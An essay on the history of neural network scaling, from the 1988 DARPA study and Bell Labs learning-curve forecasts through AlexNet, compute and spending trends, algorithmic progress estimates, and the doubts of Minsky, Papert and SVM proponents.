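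The gap between those tools and a person was a factor of a billion, or thirty doublings. At the growth rates of the time, it would have closed in 2018 with a doubling every 12 months, or in 2033 with one every 18 months. Those dates apply only to running a brain-sized network, not to training it. The panels didn't do this calculation. They looked at technologies under development, such as gallium arsenide chips and optical devices, and expected machines capable of about 10¹² connections a second within five or six years. That would have required a doubling about every four months.

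Affordable hardware reached the panels' figure about 18 years late. The neural-network chips that Kurzweil priced in 1997 processed about 2 billion connections a second for $2,000, while the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 had a combined peak speed of about 1.5 trillion connections a second. A simple extrapolation from 10 million in 1988, doubling every 18 months, would have been more accurate. It gives about 650 billion by 2012, which is too low by a factor of less than 2.5.

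The study concluded that hardware was holding back important applications, and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". *Neural Network Chips* (1988), a summary from Bell Labs, likewise says that the usefulness of neural network methods depends largely on efficient parallel hardware. Jasper Lupo, who commissioned the DARPA study, expected neural networks to be "the next major advance in computing technology".

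The applications that the panels reviewed offer only limited support for this. Of the 77 that researchers described, only four were in regular use, all on personal computers. The most commercially successful was a device that stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines, and it consisted of a single artificial neuron. The applications that the panels examined closely needed much less speed and storage than existing simulators already offered. MIT Lincoln Laboratory attributed this to a lack of funding, which may be right, but the case for bigger machines still rested on what researchers hoped to do with them. Nobody had shown that the networks in use would improve if they grew. The study lists scaling among the subjects that needed research, because the existing theory of training covered only networks of modest size and researchers wanted to build networks with millions of units.

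One of the reviewed projects did vary the size of a network. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder on the sea floor from that of a rock, using 104 echoes for training and 104 others for testing. Networks with no hidden units got about 73 per cent of the test echoes right. Accuracy rose to 86 per cent with two hidden units and 90 per cent with twelve, but was 89 per cent with 24. A larger network had little more to learn from so few examples, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that networks in general stop improving at about a dozen hidden units. To see what size can do, an experimenter has to enlarge the training set along with the network.

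### How quickly does error fall with more examples?

Learning theory in the late 1980s estimated a learning system's worst-case error from its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, *D*. This measure of flexibility is the largest number of examples that the system could label in every possible way. If the system has learned to classify *m* random examples correctly, its error rate on new ones will very probably be no worse than about *D/m*.

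A common rough estimate of *D* for a neural network was its number of weights. By that estimate, a network with ten times as many weights would need ten times as many examples for the same guarantee, which made large networks look like a poor choice. AlexNet had 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images, so its *D/m* was about 50. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the theory provided no guarantee for AlexNet.

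But a system may do much better on average than in the worst case. In 1990, Cohn and Tesauro's *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* measured average performance on tasks simple enough to repeat thousands of times. In the "majority" task, a network received 50 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to decide whether more than half were 1. In the "threshold" task, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the network had to decide whether they added up to more than 25. Neither task needed hidden units. Cohn and Tesauro also made harder versions of both, with 26 inputs, in which the last input could reverse the answer, and used three hidden units for these. They trained 20 or 40 networks at each training-set size, up to 1,000 examples, and tested each network on 2,048 new examples.

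With binary inputs, the error fell exponentially as the number of examples, *m*, grew, but with real-valued inputs it fell roughly as 1/*m*. Between 100 and 1,000 examples, a 1/*m* curve falls tenfold, while an exponential that halves every 100 examples falls 512-fold. On the simple threshold task, the 1/*m* curve accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in the suitably transformed data and the exponential for 94.3 per cent. Cohn and Tesauro were less certain about the harder binary task, where the error seemed to fall slightly more slowly than exponentially.

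All four of Cohn and Tesauro's curves lay below the worst-case bounds, which was encouraging for neural networks. But replacing binary inputs with real numbers changed the shape of the curve, so a forecaster could not safely apply a curve measured on one task to another. Error fell more slowly with real-valued inputs, and that curve was the more relevant of the two because speech and vision also have real-valued inputs. Cohn and Tesauro also excluded the runs in which a network failed to learn its training examples, between 4 and 13 per cent depending on the task. They kept the size of the networks fixed while varying the number of examples, and their largest network had only about 80 weights.

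### A forecast at Bell Labs

By 1993 researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had 60,000 images of handwritten digits and an enlarged version of LeNet, LeCun's digit-reading network. The new version had more feature maps, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern at every position in the image. Training it on all the digits would take three weeks, so the researchers wanted to predict beforehand, by extrapolating, whether it would be worth the time.

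Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) point out in *Learning Curves* that the learning curves of two networks can cross. The network that does best with 10,000 training digits, for example, may be the wrong choice for 60,000, because another that starts badly may keep improving for longer. So instead of comparing networks at a single small training size, they fitted a curve to several small runs of each network and extended it to larger training sets.

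Their formula for the error on new examples, after training on *l* examples, is

E_test = a + b/l^α

Here *a* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because a network of that design can't represent the task perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too few examples. It shrinks as a power of *l*, and the exponent α sets how fast.

Fitting three unknowns to a few noisy points is unreliable, so Cortes and colleagues also used the error on the training examples themselves. This behaves in the opposite way. A network can fit a handful of digits almost perfectly, but as the number grows it has to get some of them wrong, and its training error rises towards the same *a*:

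E_train = a − b/l^α

Adding the two equations removes the second term, and subtracting them removes *a*:

E_test + E_train = 2a

E_test − E_train = 2b/l^α

The sum of the two errors should stay constant, and half of it is *a*. The logarithm of their difference is log 2b − α log l, which is a straight line on doubly logarithmic axes. Its slope gives α and its height gives *b*. The graph also shows whether the method applies, since the points for the sum and the difference should lie on two straight lines. This method assumes that the two errors approach *a* at the same rate and from equal distances. When the distances were unequal, the researchers found that the difference between the errors still gave a straight line, and that a weighted sum could replace the plain one.

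The paper doesn't print the fitted values for LeNet, but invented figures of a plausible size show how the method works. Suppose three training runs give these error rates, in per cent:

| Training examples | Test error | Training error | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 6,000 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| 12,000 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

The sum is always 2.00, so *a* is 1.00 per cent. Quadrupling the examples from 3,000 to 12,000 halves the difference, and since 4^0.5 = 2, α is 0.5. A further fivefold increase to 60,000 divides the difference by √5, which leaves 0.36. The forecast test error is half the sum plus half the difference, or 1.00 + 0.18 = 1.18 per cent.

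Cortes and colleagues first tried the method on simple classifiers without hidden layers. They used results from up to 2,560 training digits to predict the errors with up to 15,360, and the predictions were very accurate. They then used three measurements from the enlarged LeNet, taken with up to 12,000 training digits, to predict that it would make fewer than half as many errors as the old network when trained on all 60,000. They therefore went ahead with the three weeks of training, and the measured error agreed well with the forecast.

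This was a published, quantitative and successful extrapolation of a neural network's performance, made 19 years before AlexNet by people who used it to decide how to spend computing time. A careful observer in the mid-1990s had good reason to believe that more training examples would predictably improve performance, at least for reading digits.

### From more data to larger networks

The forecast covered a fivefold increase in data. ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs were another twentyfold increase over the 60,000 digits, and photographs are much harder to classify than digits. Cohn and Tesauro's results gave reason not to assume that the same curve would apply.

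A more serious gap was that the formula included the number of examples, *l*, but not the size of the network, so the researchers had to fit *a*, *b* and α afresh for each network. In the invented example, no number of digits would bring the error below 1 per cent. Doing better would take a different network, and the formula couldn't be used to predict how much larger it would have to be. The larger version of LeNet did beat the smaller one by a wide margin once both had plenty of data, but two points aren't enough to tell whether the next enlargement would halve the error again or leave it unchanged.

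The available theory didn't help predict the effect of network size either. Physicists had used statistical mechanics to derive learning curves for simple classifiers, and for large training sets they got exponents between 1/2 and 1. Cortes and colleagues' measurements agreed with this range. They also found a pattern across three tasks that the theory didn't explain. The exponent was smaller where the remaining error *a* was larger, so a network learned harder tasks more slowly and ended with more errors. Someone interested in speech or language could have inferred that progress there would need far more data than the digit experiments suggested.

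Researchers could have begun to measure how network size affects error with the machines they had. Training a network with 100,000 connections for 20 passes through 60,000 digits takes 3.6 × 10¹¹ connection updates, counting the backward pass as twice the work of the forward one. At the speeds in the DARPA study, this would have taken about ten hours on a simulator that handled 10 million connections a second, or a little over two weeks on a Sun workstation, which is in line with the three weeks at Bell Labs. Training networks a tenth and a hundredth of the size as well would have added little time, and would have produced a graph of error against size over a hundredfold range, for one task. AlexNet used about a billion multiplications for each image, so reaching it would have meant extending the line by another factor of 10,000.

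### The curves that came later

Language offered much more data than handwriting, because text often doesn't need to be labelled by hand. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), by Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft, tested programs that chose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text shows which word is right, so it could supply the examples. Researchers had usually worked on this problem with a million words or fewer, but Banko and Brill used up to a billion. They compared four fairly simple learning methods, including a perceptron. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, with no sign of levelling off. They suggested that researchers reconsider how to divide their effort between improving algorithms and collecting more text.

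By 2001, a forecaster had a curve showing how performance on a language task changed over a thousandfold increase in data. The curve gave reason to expect that more data would continue to help. But it did not involve deep networks, and the task of choosing between "then" and "than" is far simpler than holding a conversation.

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu made measurements of deep learning that the 1990s experiments had not. They measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and looked for the best network size for each training set size. Error again followed power laws, but with exponents of only 0.07 to 0.35.

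The exponent greatly affects how much data is needed to reduce error. If error falls as a power of the number of examples, with exponent α and no floor, halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as many examples. The exponents from the older theory imply two to four times as much data. An exponent of 0.35 implies about seven times as much, and 0.07 about 20,000 times.

The older and newer exponents, however, measure slightly different things. In the Bell Labs formula, α describes how quickly a fixed network's error approaches its floor, while the low exponents of 2017 describe how total error falls as the network grows along with the data. In the invented example, α is 0.5, but quadrupling the data only reduces total test error from 1.80 to 1.40 per cent, which a power law without a floor would fit with an exponent of about 0.18. Hestness and colleagues saw a similar effect in translation, where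 networks of fixed size had exponents of 0.3 or a little more, but the exponent fell to about 0.13 when they chose the best size for each amount of data. A forecaster in 1995 who used the theoretical exponents without allowing for the floor would still have been far too optimistic about what more data could achieve.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI finally plotted error against size, data and compute for the same kind of network. They trained language models with fewer than a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. When nothing else was in short supply, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.076, the amount of text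 raised to the power 0.095, or the compute raised to the power 0.050. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore lowers the loss by 16 per cent. If the amount of text stays fixed, making the model larger eventually stops helping, much as it did in the sonar experiment with 104 echoes.

These are small gains for large increases. On the compute curve, halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. A forecaster who had somehow seen the curves in the 1990s might have found them discouraging. She also wouldn't have known what a language model with half the loss could do, since the curves measure prediction error rather than useful abilities.

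The same curve helps explain why the 64 processors in Jeff Dean's 1990 thesis were far too few. Dean recalls that neural networks were then producing impressive results on toy problems but nothing interesting on real ones. On the 2020 curve, 64 times as much compute lowers the loss by 19 per cent. That figure is for modern language models, not the networks Dean was training, but on any curve that flat, a student using 64 processors would see some improvement without a breakthrough.

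Dean describes how, in 2008, Rajat Raina and colleagues ran some learning algorithms up to 72.6 times as fast on a graphics chip as on the best conventional processor. That one chip gave slightly more than the speed-up Dean had once hoped to get from 64 processors, on top of 18 years of improvement in ordinary computers.

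## What did deep learning need besides faster hardware?

Suppose a laboratory in 1990 had acquired a computer from 2012 and nothing else from the future. It would already have had backpropagation and Yann LeCun's convolutional networks, whose units detect the same small patterns across an image. Nobody can know whether deep learning would have taken off two decades early, but two later experiments come close to testing parts of the question.

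### A 1989 network on a modern laptop

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, rebuilt the network that LeCun's group had used in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small digit images. The original training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0 per cent of 2,007 test digits. Karpathy's laptop finished the same training in about 90 seconds, and his version misread 4.1 per cent. The error rates may differ because of the data, since the original images are lost and he had to shrink digits from a later collection.

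So a computer about 3,000 times faster produced much the same network in less time. Faster hardware improves the results only if someone uses it to train a bigger network, train on more examples or make more attempts. Karpathy next added techniques invented since 1989, one after another, and then used a larger training set.

| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 network, rebuilt | 7,291 | 4.09% |
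| With a newer measure of error | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Also a newer rule for adjusting weights | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Also shifting images by up to a pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Also dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Newer methods, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

After the first two changes, the network classified every training digit correctly but still misclassified many new ones. This is called overfitting: the network memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common. Shifting the images makes memorising harder, and so does dropout, which switches off random units during training. Together, the newer methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors, while more data alone removed a third.

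Both improvements needed more computation. Karpathy estimates that the newer methods would have increased the training time on the Sun workstation from three days to nearly twelve. The run with more data made 100 passes through 50,000 images, which was about 30 times as much work as the original and would have taken three months on the Sun.

A researcher could have thought of shifting a picture by one pixel without a modern computer. But finding out which ideas work takes many trials. If each run takes three days, a researcher can do about 120 a year, while the laptop can do that many in three hours. Some of what looks like progress in ideas therefore came from faster hardware too. Karpathy also knew which techniques had succeeded, and even he soon ran out of easy improvements. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

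### Old methods in a large network

Karpathy kept the network small and changed the methods. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used 1980s backpropagation to train networks with up to 12 million weights. The networks didn't even have LeCun's convolutional design. They learned from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, on a graphics card that ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

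The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35 per cent. The previous record, from a more complicated method, was 0.39 per cent. A difference of four digits could easily be luck, but a plain network had at least matched the best known methods. Size seemed to help. Networks with 1.3, 3.3, 6.7 and 12.1 million weights had error rates of 0.49, 0.46, 0.41 and 0.35 per cent. However, a fifth network, with nine hidden layers and 8.9 million weights, did worse than the one with 6.7 million, at 0.44 per cent.

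Many researchers had thought that backpropagation couldn't train such deep networks. At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the error signal by the slope of the units' activation function. For the S-shaped function common in the 1980s, that slope is at most a quarter, so unless large weights compensate, five layers shrink the signal to less than a thousandth of its size and the lowest layers hardly learn. Cireşan and colleagues wondered whether deep networks really failed or "just need more training time". Their best network trained for 114.5 hours. The same training would have taken more than six months on the ordinary processor, and between two and four years on a Cray supercomputer at the speed given in the 1988 DARPA study.

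Cireşan and colleagues did use one newer technique. Before every pass they randomly rotated, stretched and wobbled the training digits, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Without these new examples, a network with 12 million weights could easily have memorised the 60,000 digits. The wobbling dates from 2003, but it didn't depend on any discovery that was out of reach in 1990. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", and they had a good case for handwritten digits.

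Photographs are harder than digits to turn into new training examples. Distorting an image of a 7 gives thousands of plausible 7s, but distorting a photograph of one ambulance doesn't show what other ambulances look like from behind. A laboratory in 1990 would therefore have needed real, labeled photographs.

### What went into AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li began collecting such photographs at Princeton in 2007. Her previous collection had 9,000 images. The new one, ImageNet, eventually had 14 million, in nearly 22,000 categories. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". According to Understanding AI, she planned to find candidates with Google's image search and pay students to check them, until she and a graduate student calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years, with three people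 checking each image.

Li turned part of ImageNet into a contest, and in 2010 and 2011 the winners used support vector machines, one of the mathematically tidier methods that had displaced neural networks. The 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing systems, and the 2011 winner barely improved on it, so for two years the sceptics seemed to be right. A huge collection of labelled images was not enough by itself, at least with the methods most people were using.

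The graphics chips were developed for video games, which need to draw many parts of the screen at once. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use its chips for other calculations. Before that, as Cireşan and colleagues describe, anyone who wanted to run a neural network on a graphics chip had to rewrite it as drawing operations. A few people did so in 2005, with modest gains in speed. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) puts the speedup from moving deep learning to graphics chips at 5 to 15 times initially and more than 35 times by 2012.

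Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, intended CUDA, the company's software for general computing on graphics cards, for uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 per cent by the end of 2008, and CUDA downloads declined for three years after 2009. Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech recogniser in 2009. He told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, but the company refused when he then asked for a free one.

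Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet, a network with 500,000 units, on the photographs for five or six days, using two gaming cards that cost about $500 each. They used "rectified" units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The slope is 1 wherever a unit is active, so the units' function no longer shrinks the error signal. In a test on smaller images, a network with these units learned about six times as fast. They also used dropout and trained AlexNet on random crops and mirror images of the photographs.

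Some of these ingredients can be expressed as years of hardware progress. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the 35-fold gain from graphics chips equals nearly eight years of progress, and the sixfold gain from rectified units equals about four. Without either gain, and with everything else unchanged, a similar network might not have appeared until about 2024. This estimate is rough because the two gains come from different tests. Dropout is harder to convert, and so is ImageNet, because faster hardware can't make up for missing photographs.

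### Where did the training data come from?

A 1990s laboratory with a large grant could have afforded to store ImageNet. Its 14 million photographs take up 1.4 terabytes at 100 kilobytes each, which would have cost about $310,000 to store at the 1997 disk price and about $190 at the 2012 price. Moving them over a one-megabit line would have taken 130 days and cost about $28,000 at 1996 rates.

But in 1995 there weren't 14 million suitable photographs online. Few people had digital cameras, and home modems were slow. Li could use an image search engine because, by 2007, millions of people could afford to take, keep and upload digital pictures. Cheap storage and bandwidth helped deep learning more by letting the public put photographs online than by lowering a laboratory's costs.

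The same goes for text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted for. It contains about 9 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At four bytes each, the tokens would have fitted on about $8,000 worth of disks in 1997, but most of the pages didn't exist yet, and Reddit's users hadn't picked them out.

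Somebody in the 1990s could have linked the growth of disks and networks to training data. Learning curves from Bell Labs had shown that more examples reduced error predictably. But George Gilder and Jakob Nielsen, who extrapolated bandwidth, were thinking about services for customers. Moravec came closer in his 1998 exchange with Robin Hanson about accumulated knowledge, but he had no graph of how that knowledge would grow.

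Shane Legg connected hardware trends to the growth of training data, but only around the turn of the century. Experiments in 2001 with a billion words of text supported him. No well-known forecast from the 1990s used storage or bandwidth trends to predict when web-sized training sets would arrive. The idea that large datasets mattered was still unpopular in 2007, and Fei-Fei Li recalls that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data".

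### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

The compute that researchers used did not follow a single trend. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it doubled every 20 months before 2010, with a plausible range of 17 to 29 months, but this is based on only 19 systems over 58 years. For 2010 to 2022, they estimate a doubling time of six months, with a range of four to nine, based on 72 ordinary-sized systems. They also see a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. They attribute this to corporate budgets. They chose the members of the group by judgement, and say that other readings of the data are possible.

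On the older trend, training compute had reached about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations by 2010. AlexNet used over 3,000 times as much, a level the old trend would not have reached until about 2031. The trend was therefore a poor guide to how much compute researchers could use once they had a reason to. AlexNet needed only two gaming cards, which almost any university laboratory could afford.

A trend in price-performance would have given a much better forecast. In late 1995, $1,000 bought about 150 million operations a second, based on the price of Intel's Pentium Pro. AlexNet's two graphics cards provided about 3 trillion for the same money, about 20,000 times as many, or 14.3 doublings. Nobody in 1995 knew what AlexNet would require, but someone who did, and who expected a doubling every 18 months, would have predicted it for 2017, only five years late.

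Training budgets grew after AlexNet. The research group Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 770 million times AlexNet's 6.5 × 10¹⁷, or 29.5 doublings in 12.8 years.

To split this growth, let *H* be the growth in computing power per dollar and *B* the growth in spending:

H × B = 770 million

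With a doubling time of *d* months, *H* is 2^(153.6/d), because 12.8 years is 153.6 months. *B* is whatever remains, which also includes any gain from using the chips more efficiently. The table gives the split for the three doubling times that had support in the 1990s.

| Hardware doubling time | Cheaper hardware, *H* | Larger budgets, *B* | Hardware's share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 84 | 9.1 million | 22% |
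| 18 months | 370 | 2.1 million | 29% |
| 12 months | 7,100 | 108,000 | 43% |

A hardware curve from the 1990s could have shown *H* but not *B*. If compute per dollar doubled every 18 months and spending stayed at AlexNet's level, training compute would reach Grok 4's level in about 2057. Larger budgets brought that date forward by more than thirty years. A forecaster could have guessed that companies would spend heavily on a technology once it worked, but no hardware trend showed when that spending would begin.

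Actual costs suggest that even these figures overstate hardware's contribution. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots the cost of the most expensive training run to date, which rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions today. If a run now costs $300 million and spending has grown 2.1 million times since AlexNet, AlexNet should have cost about $140. But six days' wear on its $1,000 worth of gaming cards, assuming they last three years, comes to about $5. Such cards are cheap for the amount of arithmetic they do, and companies now pay far more for chips designed for data centres.

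Current growth rates give a similar split between spending and hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute of leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5 times. Chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the separate estimate for compute, and spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the doublings. Part of the money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

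### How fast have the methods improved?

Better methods let developers reach the same result with less compute, and researchers usually measure this "algorithmic progress" by the size of the reduction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hardware that doubles in performance every 18 months improves about 25-fold in seven years, so methods and hardware contributed similar amounts to progress in recognising photographs.

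Language models seem to have improved much faster. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a factor of about 3 a year from the falling prices of open-weight models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year for reaching a level of ability that another model has already reached.

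Ho now thinks that such figures are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he reports published estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. His earlier calculation had wrongly assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that correcting this could lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine. Ho also finds his own best guess hard to explain, because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs aren't different enough to make that plausible.

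Estimates of algorithmic progress include more than algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually take algorithmic progress to be whatever improvement the growth in compute fails to explain. Economists similarly attribute to "technology" any growth that extra workers and machines can't account for. Better training data therefore counts as better algorithms. Patel and Han tried to separate the two by training small models on combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations per model, the newer data cut the compute required by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They add that the main value of new designs may have been to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which small experiments can't measure.

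Gundlach and colleagues found another reason by removing improvements from modern language models one at a time and retraining the models. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the gains they could measure or find in other studies came to less than 100-fold for small models, far below 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The biggest change was from the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. The second scale-dependent change was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Extrapolating the measurements to about 10²² operations, the 2023 point on the trend for notable models, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes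 account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. But the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the 3,360-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation.

### Can compute and ideas be separated?

If the value of an idea depends on scale, its share of the credit depends on the order of events. Epoch AI gives the transformer's advantage over the LSTM as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Suppose a transformer trained with the larger amount does as well as an LSTM with 26 times as much, or 7.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Starting from an LSTM at 10¹⁵, the total gain is 780-fold. There are two ways to divide it:

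- If the transformer comes first, the idea contributes a factor of 6.3 and the compute that follows contributes 124.
- If the compute comes first, it contributes a factor of 30 and the idea contributes 26.

On a logarithmic scale, the idea gets 28 per cent of the credit in the first case and 49 per cent in the second. Neither figure is more correct, because the idea and compute each made the other more valuable.

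This doesn't make the two interchangeable. Grok 4 learned from more text than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI's methods were weaker. Conversely, a researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1990 would have had little chance of discovering how good it was. At the speed the DARPA study recorded, a Cray would have needed nearly four months to perform 10¹⁵ operations, enough for one small training run at the scale where the measured advantage was only 6.3-fold.

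## Were the researchers who doubted neural networks unreasonable?

Geoffrey Hinton recalled in his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that most serious researchers in machine learning had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Many were getting good results from other methods. They also knew of a mathematical case against neural networks, then nearly thirty years old.

### Minsky and Papert on scaling

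In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert worked out what a network with a single layer of adjustable weights can and cannot compute. In their perceptron, each fixed detector examines part of a picture, and the machine answers "yes" if the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs exceeds a threshold.

If each detector covers only a small area, no choice of weights lets the machine determine whether a figure is in one piece. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces. A certain change at its left end joins the pieces, so that change must push the total above the threshold. A change at the right end also joins them, so it must do the same. Making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again. But no detector covers both ends, so the two increases add up, the total is higher than with either change alone, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

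Letting detectors take input from anywhere in the picture doesn't help much, because on a grid of 100 by 100 points, each would need input from many hundreds of points at once. For some other tasks, the right weights exist but are useless in practice, because the ratio of the largest to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. Even if the ratio only doubled with each point, a picture of 20 points would need some weights about a million times as large as others.

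These theorems don't cover networks with several trainable layers. Minsky and Papert also had an empirical argument. Perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, which usually worked well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the problems became harder. Making them bigger or running them for longer seldom helped much. This is compatible with Rosenblatt's 1958 curves, in which larger perceptrons made fewer errors at telling squares from circles, because that is a very simple problem. Anyone who had extended those curves to harder tasks would have expected better results than perceptrons achieved.

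Minsky had a more practical reason too. In a 1981 interview quoted by Liu, he recalled his early hope that a big enough random network might, by luck, learn to imagine things. He decided that either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", more than he could afford to build. His own 1951 machine had 40 neurons. AlexNet had about half a million units, so his guess about the scale was good.

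After backpropagation revived the field, Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, said the new networks hadn't answered the old objection. One of them had needed 2,232 training steps to learn "exclusive or", which has only four cases. He also rejected the idea that better computers had caused the revival, since the famous demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was right about that. The symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues had 17 adjustable numbers and saw about 91,000 examples, so training it took roughly 10 million arithmetic operations, which a 1-MIPS machine could do in about ten seconds. Papert attributed the revival to cultural fashion, including the public's vague awareness of supercomputers.

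Minsky and Papert added a chapter to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, suggesting that the new theories might be "built on quicksand". They pointed out that the experiments all used toy-sized problems and that no analysis showed performance would hold up at a realistic size. This was a fair description of the evidence in 1988, and the DARPA study of that year also listed scaling as an open question. But Papert went beyond this evidence when he said that networks "scale very badly", which nobody had shown for networks with several layers.

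Papert complained, with some justice, that people had wrongly taken the 1969 book to mean that neural networks had no future, when more than half of it described surprising things that perceptrons could do. He predicted that neither neural networks nor rule-based programs would win, because different kinds of thinking need different mechanisms. That prediction has done badly, since developers now use the same basic network design for text, images and sound.

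### A rival with a better theory

The support vector machine, which displaced neural networks in the 1990s, came from the Bell Labs group where Yann LeCun worked. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, traces it to work she did in Paris in 1989 comparing neural networks with older methods. In 1991 her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to implement an algorithm by the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik, and they combined it with the kernel trick.

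A support vector machine turns each input into a very large number of fixed features. It then finds the flat boundary that separates the two classes of examples with the widest possible gap, which limits overfitting. The kernel trick makes this practical by comparing pairs of examples without writing out all their features. A given set of examples and settings has one best boundary, whereas a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. In his lecture, Hinton says that support vector machines took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory.

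Hinton also describes support vector machines as a clever reincarnation of the perceptron, because they have only one layer of adjustable weights and can't learn their own features. This limitation didn't matter for many problems. Statisticians often had fewer than a hundred measurements per example, a lot of noise and a fairly simple pattern to find, and Hinton thinks support vector machines are a sensible choice for such data. Researchers who tested both methods on such problems and dropped neural networks were following the evidence.

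Handwriting was different, because neural networks were already doing well there. In a 2021 conversation that Liu reprints, Peter Norvig's interviewer recalls the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller telling him in about 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. Norvig remembers researchers discussing what to change to get "sample number 347" right. He thought they were tailoring their systems to the test data, but now says the results should have been a sign that the approach was good. If these memories are accurate, some doubters had seen neural networks perform best and dismissed the results. They still had a reason not to generalise from handwriting, since there are only ten digits, they are made of simple strokes, and the training sets were unusually large.

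### Two bets at Bell Labs

In 1995 Vapnik made two bets with Larry Jackel, the head of the Bell Labs group. The terms below follow Hinton's account in his lecture. "Big networks" means big neural networks trained with backpropagation.

| Question | Jackel | Vapnik | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2000, will people understand theoretically why big networks work well on large data sets? | Yes | No | They did not |
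| By 2005, will people still be using big networks of this kind? | Yes | No | They were |

Each man lost one bet. On the first question, "understand" meant a theory that gave conditions and bounds, and Vapnik would also win if he found the theory himself.

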